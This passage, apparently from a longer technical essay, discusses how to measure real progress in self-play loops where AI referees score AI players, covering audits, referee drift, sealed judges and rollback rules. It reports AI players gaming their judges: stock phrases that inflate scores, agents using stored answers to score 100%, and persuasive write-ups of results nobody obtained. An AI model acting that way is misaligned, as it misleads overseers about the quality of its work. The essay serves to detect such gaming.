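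One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but the other three also accepted more of the system's papers. The absolute rates mean little, since one reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another 86%. No human expert graded any of the papers. The writer also started as a single model call that couldn't run experiments, so a higher acceptance rate could partly reflect more convincing accounts of results that nobody had obtained.

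Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias towards AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-referee baseline accepted these 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After replacing a reviewer, the new system therefore collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. If p₊ is a reviewer's accuracy on accepted human papers, p₋ its accuracy on rejected ones and r the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects, its score is based on

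p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. But it was less accurate on human papers than the biased baseline (80% versus 88%), and it accepted far fewer of them than the 50% that had really been accepted. The formula also treats every collected AI paper as deserving rejection, which nobody checked. Equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the two groups of papers were equally good. The method could still be useful for essays if people first confirmed which of the previously accepted ones were bad.

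For proofs, the labels were human grades of solutions to Olympiad problems. The new system found its best grader at about a third of the baseline's search cost. Three graders, one of them this new grader, then marked each prover's solutions to 20 problems from 0 to 7:

| Prover | Average from all three graders | Average without the new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Found with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 |
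| Found with the new system | 4.33 | 4.03 |

The new prover's lead over the human design disappears without the grader that evolved alongside it, so that lead depends on the choice of grader. Its lead over the fixed-grader prover remains, but with only 20 problems the standard errors are about 0.4 points. In a separate comparison on 548 human-graded proofs, the full system's grader gave the same grade as the human graders 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a control in which graders also evolved but never took over the grading during the search.

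The programming experiment gives the best evidence of how well success on labelled examples carries over to players' work, because executed tests showed which programs were correct. Seven code reviewers served in succession. The first six accepted at least 82% of the failing programs they saw, so they hardly helped the search. Only the last was clearly selective. On programs that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 47% of the passing ones and 19% of the failing ones, while its predecessors had accepted 89% and 85%. Discrimination, the difference between the two acceptance rates, thus rose from 0.04 to 0.28, but mainly because the last reviewer rejected far more of both passing and failing programs.

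The best programmer appeared before this last reviewer took over. It solved 23 of 28 new tasks, against the baseline's 21, and the reviewers' verdicts probably contributed little to this small lead. Iacob and colleagues point out that most of the useful edits changed code that the programmer and the reviewer shared.

A fixed reviewer clearly did cause trouble in another test, where all 75 of the writer's validation papers were accepted by the end. A gate based on human labels is a sensible protection against this, but Iacob and colleagues warn that poor labels let referees drift and good ones confine them to the labellers' standards. The case of the reviewers of failing programs suggests also including the players' own recent work among the labelled examples.

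### How many outputs people need to grade

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes a typical audit. Two of the authors graded 235 responses that GPT-4o had also graded. GPT-4o agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%. For an agreement rate p on n randomly chosen responses, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 · √(0.902 · 0.098/235) ≈ 0.038.

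Agreement with the first rater on all responses is therefore probably between 86.4% and 94.0%. To halve the margin of error, the raters would have to grade four times as many responses. The difference between the two raters is larger than this margin, so a second rater may help more than a larger sample.

For referee exploitation, the false-positive rate matters more, and it can be estimated only from bad outputs. Suppose 24 of 235 essays are bad and the referee accepts six of them. The estimated rate is 25%, but a formula suited to small samples gives a range of 12% to 45%. Designers can learn more from the same amount of human reading if people read mainly essays the referee accepted, especially those with the highest scores. If people find no invented figures in 60 randomly chosen accepted essays, the share of all accepted essays that contain them is probably below 3/60, or 5%.

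An audit can also correct the referee's overall pass rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into its estimate of quality. The simplest version solves the earlier formula for the pass rate to find the share of good outputs:

a = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a human audit finds that the referee accepts 90% of good essays and 30% of bad ones. A pass rate of 72% then means that 70% of the essays are good. If the players later learn to get 60% of their bad essays accepted, without writing any more good ones, the pass rate rises to 81%, and an estimate from the old audit figures would wrongly put the share of good essays at 85%. People therefore have to repeat the audit as the players train.

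To find out whether the players improved, people should compare old and new essays in random order, without knowing which is which. The differences are often small, so this takes many comparisons. If readers prefer the new essay in 55% of 200 comparisons, the true rate could be from 48% to 62%. About 385 comparisons are needed for a margin of error of five points.

### What human labels cost, and where people go wrong

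In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories, which would take about 670 hours at ten minutes a pair. The researchers still needed more training data, so they added pairs for which several leading models chose the same story regardless of which was shown first. The resulting referee agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude-4-Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

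This modest accuracy was enough to train a player whose stories people preferred. On 300 new prompts, human readers chose the trained player's stories 72.4% of the time and its starting version's 17.5% of the time. The trained player also beat Gemini-2.5-Pro by 59.1% to 25.4%. These results are some of the best evidence that a referee built partly on human labels can improve open-ended writing. But Li and colleagues note that their referee reflects the taste of its particular annotators, and that people often disagree about creative writing.

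*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations may be unreliable ground truth, and that judges trained on them inherit their biases and inconsistencies. Zhou cites earlier evidence that people, like reward models, can prefer a convincing answer to a correct one.

Training can make this worse, as with the programs and sales pitches described earlier. Friendliness could have a similar effect. The 2025 study of warm and empathetic models found that training for warmth made them less reliable and more sycophantic, so graders who reward a warm tone may be selecting for errors they don't notice.

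Human grades can anchor a referee's verdicts only to the extent that the players can't influence those grades, and a persuasive essay is designed to influence its reader. Auditors can reduce the problem by checking the facts separately from judging the writing, with the sources in front of them and enough time to read them. Designers can also plant errors in some essays without telling the auditors. If auditors miss 40% of the planted errors, their approval of the other essays is only limited evidence that those essays are accurate.

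## Telling real gains from a change in the referee

People can't audit every update, so between audits designers mostly watch the referee's average score. If the referee is also training, as in the J-Zero loop of Chu and colleagues, the averages in rounds one and ten aren't comparable because they come from different referees.

Good records solve part of this problem. Before the run, designers set aside some prompts to keep out of training. They save every version of the players and the referee, have each version of the players answer the prompts, and have each version of the referee score all the answers. With five versions of each, this gives a table of 25 average scores. The loop's log contains only the five in which the players and the referee come from the same round.

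### Splitting a rise in score

Suppose a loop trains players to write essays on questions such as whether to charge drivers, and the referee accepts or rejects each essay. These are invented acceptance rates for the first and last versions:

| | First players | Last players |
|---|---|---|
| First referee | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Last referee | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The log shows a rise from 0.50 to 0.80. With J₀ and π₀ for the first referee and players, and J₁ and π₁ for the last ones, the rise splits into two parts:

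J₁(π₁) − J₀(π₀) = [J₀(π₁) − J₀(π₀)] + [J₁(π₁) − J₀(π₁)]

0.80 − 0.50 = (0.62 − 0.50) + (0.80 − 0.62) = 0.12 + 0.18.

The players improved by 0.12 under the first referee's standard. The other 0.18 comes from a change in the standard, since both referees scored the same essays. (Measured with the last referee instead, the players gained 0.14, so it makes sense to report both figures.)

The last referee seems to have mostly become more lenient towards everything, since it also accepts 0.16 more of the first players' essays (bottom-left cell). If that cell had stayed at 0.50, the referee would have raised its scores only for newer essays, either because it had learned to recognise real improvements or because it had adapted to the players' habits. Someone would have to read the essays whose verdicts changed to find out which.

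Even the 0.12 gain may exist only in the first referee's scores, because the players had the chance to learn that referee's errors. Zhou's GSM8K players raised their pass rate without becoming more accurate, and a rise like that would appear in the table as the players' progress. The first referee could also understate progress. If it can't tell good essays from better ones, its scores will rise little even when the players have improved.

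Blind comparisons by human readers can test whether the 0.12 gain is real. If the share of essays that meet the standard really rose by 12 percentage points, and readers chose at random whenever both essays or neither met it, they would prefer the new essay 50 + 12/2 = 56% of the time. Suppose they prefer it in only 52% of 1,000 comparisons. The true rate is then probably between 49% and 55%, and the observed 52% corresponds to a gain of 0.04, far smaller than even the gain in the first referee's scores.

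Researchers have used such tables to track GAN training. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, saved 20 versions each of a generator and its discriminator and had every discriminator judge every generator's images. Later generators fooled more of the discriminators and also scored better on a standard measure of image quality. On hand-drawn apples, the untrained generator scored highest on that measure, while ratings based on the table matched the visible improvement.

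Olsson and colleagues warn that the ratings are only relative to the other versions in the table, and that a generator can get a high rating by repeatedly making the same good image.

### Rescoring a fixed set of graded outputs

The table shows that the standard has changed, but not whether the new standard is better. To judge that, designers need a fixed set of outputs that people have already graded, and the current referee must rescore them in every round. Because the outputs and the human grades stay the same, any shift beyond random noise must come from the referee.

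In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how many graded outputs this takes. Li simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers and replaced the judge, a Gemini model, with a different Gemini model after the first 300. The new judge's average scores differed from the old judge's by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li's test detected the replacement in all 60 runs with 200 graded answers and one rescoring for every five new answers, but in only four runs with 50 graded answers and one rescoring for every 20 new answers.

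Frequent checking raises the risk of a false alarm, because every look at the data is another chance for a fluke. When Li ran an ordinary significance test after each rescoring, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's own test did so in 3%. This test works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the bettor's capital ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. Designers can therefore check after every answer without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

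A referee can change in serious ways that its average score alone doesn't show. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same 220 to 300 machine-learning research proposals. The table gives the change in average score, measured in standard deviations.

| Judge | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% of proposals that changed |
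|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Gemma's average hardly changed because the new version scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise. Qwen's turnover was 37 percentage points, and rescoring with the same version accounts for about 25 of them.

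These were ordinary model updates, and a referee that trains with the players might change differently. But the three patterns matter for self-play because each affects training differently. If every score rises by the same amount, GRPO cancels the shift, and designers only have to correct the scores they report. If the ranking changes, training rewards different work, and converting old scores to new ones can't undo that. If the referee gives nearly everything the same score, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding such a judge and estimate that about 200 calls are enough to tell the three cases apart.

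Designers should rescore fixed outputs even if they believe the referee is frozen, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge rescored the same 150 answers a day later and changed some of its labels, though the researchers had changed nothing. They then pinned the judge's version and redid the affected comparisons in a single batch. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes a precaution that takes little work, in which every judge rescores the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection.

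However, a referee can score the old outputs exactly as before while the players exploit a trick that appears in none of them. Designers should therefore add newly graded outputs to the set after each human audit. They should keep the results on the original set separate, since a change in the set would otherwise look like a change in the referee.

### Matches between earlier and later players

In debate, designers can also test the players by having different versions compete. A stable win rate against the current opponent does not show whether the players are improving, because both may be improving equally fast or not at all.

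Players can beat each new opponent without making lasting progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe this as the most common outcome when two populations evolve against each other. In a debate about charging drivers, the author might appeal to fairness until the critic learns to attack such appeals. The author then switches to statistics, and the critic learns to attack those but forgets how to answer appeals to fairness. The author can now return to fairness, and the cycle starts again.

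Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles in their debate experiment by matching saved authors with critics from 5% of the training run earlier and later. Against a fixed critic, later authors won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Critics improved against a fixed author until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

The author's accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same time as its win rate, so the wins probably reflected real progress. Without hidden answers, this would be much less certain, because the same referee decided every match and a later version of the author could win by exploiting it better. Matches between neighbouring versions also don't show whether a late version can still beat a much earlier one.

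Designers can test that with a few matches between distant versions. After the run, they can also match mid-training players against later opponents they never met. Recording who beat whom as well as the totals helps. As *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) points out, ranking by total wins puts a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents above one that beats 498, even if the first loses to the second.

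Beating many old opponents doesn't prove general progress either. Simione and Nolfi cite earlier experiments in which robots evolved against an archive of all their past opponents. The robots got better at beating the archive but ended up less effective than robots that had evolved without it.

### Length, style and diversity

Counts of words, headings and stock phrases can show where a higher score came from, although they don't measure whether an essay is good. If scores and lengths rise together, for example, designers can compare old and new essays of similar length to see how much of the gain remains.

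Such features often lead models to the wrong choice. In their survey of self-play, Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%. With a rubric, both reached 75%, which still leaves many errors for players to exploit.

Yu and colleagues measure diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of text a set contains. Ten essays with nothing in common, each copied ten times, would score 10. A falling score can reveal a collapse that the average reward doesn't show, as when nearly all the generated research abstracts were about microplastics and oysters. But the score depends on how one measures similarity, and a varied set of essays can still be bad.

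Repeated phrases can also reveal that higher scores don't reflect real gains. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a document-review agent's prompt to raise the agent's scores. The program made the agent start every explanation with stock phrases that raised the judge's scores. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. Counting repeated openings would probably have revealed the problem.

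Designers should also monitor the referee's replies. When Google DeepMind's referee judged alone, its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. Its weights were frozen, so the players' solutions must have caused this.

### Checking the sealed referee

A sealed referee can share the training referee's weaknesses, so using several sealed referees helps a little, especially if designers report each one's scores separately. *EvoRS*, for instance, ranked first in writing and roleplay under all three of its final judges, although the size of its roleplay lead varied. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one judge's preferences.

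Designers also need to know how well the sealed referee agrees with people, which is easy to overestimate. In September 2026, Wahi reported tuning a judge of code quality on 15 directories of code. The judge exactly matched the reference score on 80% of those directories, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The full set appears to have included the 15, in which case agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%.

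Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the rest. The drop may therefore partly reflect errors in those labels, and 51.9% isn't a direct measure of agreement with people. Fifteen directories are also few enough that chance could affect the results. Still, the 80% was clearly a poor guide to how the judge would do elsewhere.

To avoid this, designers can divide the human-graded examples into three sets, as *JET* (2026) does for its judge of software agents. They use one set to improve the referee, another to choose the final version, and a third only to report its accuracy. All essays on the same topic should go into the same set, because a referee tuned on essays about charging drivers has an advantage with other essays on that question.

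### SealedLoop

In most loops, the designers can ignore the sealed referee's verdict. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (November 2026), Huang, Wan and colleagues instead use a sealed judge to decide whether to keep each update. Their system, SealedLoop, trains simulated robot arms and driving software. In each round, the loop's own judge selects what to learn from, and training produces a candidate to replace the current version. The sealed judge then compares this candidate with the current version under conditions hidden from the training process.

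SealedLoop defines several quantities:

- The reported gain is the candidate's improvement according to the loop's own judge, on the loop's own test material. One version of the judge scores both the candidate and the current version.
- The sealed gain is the improvement in true score on the hidden material.
- The judge gap is the reported gain minus the sealed gain.

The judge gap has two causes, which one can separate by measuring the true gain on the loop's own material:

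judge gap = (reported gain − true gain on own material) + (true gain on own material − sealed gain).

The first bracket is judge error, and the second is the transfer gap, the part of a real gain that doesn't carry over to new conditions. In the invented essay example, the gain on the same prompts was 0.12 by the first referee's judgments and 0.04 by readers' judgments, so the judge error is 0.08. If readers found a gain of only 0.01 on unfamiliar topics, the transfer gap would be 0.03. The logged rise of 0.30 would then consist of 0.18 from the changed standard, 0.08 from judge error, and a real gain of 0.04, of which 0.01 transferred.

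SealedLoop tests each candidate by running it and the current version under the same hidden conditions and recording the difference in score. After each pair of runs, it updates a range for the true average difference, using the same betting idea as Li's test. It accepts the candidate once the whole range is above zero and rejects it once the whole range is below. If the budget runs out first, it keeps the current version. The chance of accepting a worse candidate or rejecting a better one is at most 5% per decision, however often it checks the results.

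### What the sealed test found

In the robot-arm experiments, the loop's own judge was a classifier that used the final camera images. Over 45 rounds, it kept 13 candidates, including one that was worse than the version it replaced, and rolled back three that the sealed judge confirmed as better. In one round, it accepted 65 of 196 failures as successes. In some of these, the gripper was still holding the object at the edge of the basket, which looked much like a success. These mistakes did limited damage, since the robots improved about as much as those under the sealed judge.

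The driving software did worse. The loop's own judge kept three of 30 candidates, and all three performed worse in a city excluded from the training data. In separate runs where the sealed judge chose which candidates to keep, it kept none of 15.

A perfect judge of the loop's own material wouldn't have prevented such errors. In another set of driving runs, the candidates really improved on that material, by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lost 0.08 to 0.11 in the new city. Decisions based on the true scores for the loop's own material would have kept 8 of those 15 candidates.

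Among 76 pairs of driving systems with known differences, the sealed test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. When Huang and colleagues built a driving loop that could improve, the score in the new city rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed test and to 0.649 with the loop's own judge. It reached 0.689 with true scores on the loop's own material, because the gains in this loop did transfer and the more cautious sealed test had left many small ones undecided.

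They also tried the five most obvious substitutes for the classifier (four general vision-language models and a reward model for robots). Only two accepted fewer of the 196 deceptive failures than the classifier. None made the right keep-or-reject decision as often as the classifier, mostly because their tests were undecided or they rejected real successes.

### What transfers to language

Self-play with language models can use SealedLoop's procedure directly, but it lacks a sealed judge as good as SealedLoop's, which was the true score in simulation. For essays, the sealed judge would have to be blinded human readers or another model, and the 5% guarantee would then cover only what those readers or that model prefer. If the training referee and the sealed judge both score invented figures as if they were real, the test can accept, with high confidence, players that invent more of them.

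Human comparisons also contain less information than the robot scores. An ordinary fixed-size test needs about 780 comparisons to detect a true preference of 55% four times out of five, and a sequential test may need more. Comparing the players with the last accepted version every few rounds may work better, because small gains can add up to one that readers notice.

The transfer gap is probably the most useful idea to borrow. Players that practise on transport policy may write better essays on that topic and worse ones on everything else. Grading essays on the practice topics can't reveal this, even if the grades are perfect. The sealed prompts should therefore cover topics and formats that the loop doesn't use. We can't infer from the robot and driving results how large this gap usually is for language.

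### When to stop and roll back

Designers should choose the stopping rules before the run, because a rising score makes warnings easy to explain away. A reasonable rule is to pause when the reward has risen between two outside checks but results from either blind readers or the sealed referee show no gain. They should also pause if the referee's ranking of the fixed outputs changes by more than normal noise, or if an audit finds more bad essays among those the referee accepts. A fall in diversity or a jump in length is a reason to bring the next audit forward rather than pause, since neither is necessarily harmful.

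If the audit confirms a problem, designers should restore the players and the referee together to the last version that passed an outside check, rather than the one with the highest training score. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, proposed returning to the peak version for programming tasks, where performance rose and then collapsed. But when Huang and colleagues applied the same rule to scores from their driving loop's own judge, it kept eight candidates, all worse than the versions they replaced.

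Designers also need a rule for undecided results. SealedLoop rolls back the update, which is sensible when a bad version would write the next round's training data. If comparisons are expensive and the update is small, designers can continue provisionally with the new version, as long as they save the last confirmed one and don't count the gain until readers confirm it.

Researchers should check the scoring code before attributing a change in scores to the players or the referee. In one of Wahi's early experiments, an update deleted a judge's rubric. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the loop selected the broken version as the best.

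### How a sealed referee wears out

Every time designers use the sealed referee to choose between versions, some information about it enters the loop. A single keep-or-reject decision reveals little, but ten of them can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. If designers try many updates and keep those that pass, they gradually select players that suit the sealed referee's biases, even though they never use its scores as a reward.

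Picking the version with the highest score also exaggerates how good that version is. Suppose 20 versions all write acceptable essays half the time, and the sealed referee judges a separate sample of 200 essays from each. Even if all its verdicts are correct, the top-scoring version will on average appear 6.6 percentage points better than it is. A sequential test has a similar bias because it stops when the results look unusually good. Such a test can show that a gain exists, but designers need further comparisons to estimate its size.

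Several precautions slow the rate at which a sealed test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Wahi's system reveals only the overall pass rate on its hidden cases, never which ones failed. SealedLoop drew new conditions for each robot-arm round but reused the same driving material. New prompts prevent players from adapting to particular questions, but they can't remove a sealed model's biases. Designers should therefore also keep a second sealed referee, or preferably a group of readers, for a single final comparison.

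Hidden material can also leak. In another of Wahi's experiments, agents found stored answers on the computer and scored 100% on tasks where they scored 68.1% without access to them. The perfect score showed that they had used the answers, because the tests included a faulty case that no honest agent could pass. For essays, designers could add a criterion to the rubric that requires a figure found in no source. If a player earns the point, either it has seen the rubric or the referee is giving credit for something it can't verify.

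### What to report

A report should give the scores of every player version under every referee version, or at least those of the first and last players under the first and last referees, so that readers can tell how much of a change in score comes from the players and how much from the referee. It should name the exact version of every judge, list each judge's scores separately, and state how often the designers consulted the sealed referee before choosing the final players. It should also include runs that collapsed, because otherwise readers could mistake the best of several runs for a typical one.

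The main result should come from prompts and readers not used in any earlier decision. In the invented example, a paper should report how often new readers prefer the last players' essays on unfamiliar topics, with the margin of error and the number of comparisons. It should give the rise from 0.50 to 0.80 only as a record of the training reward.
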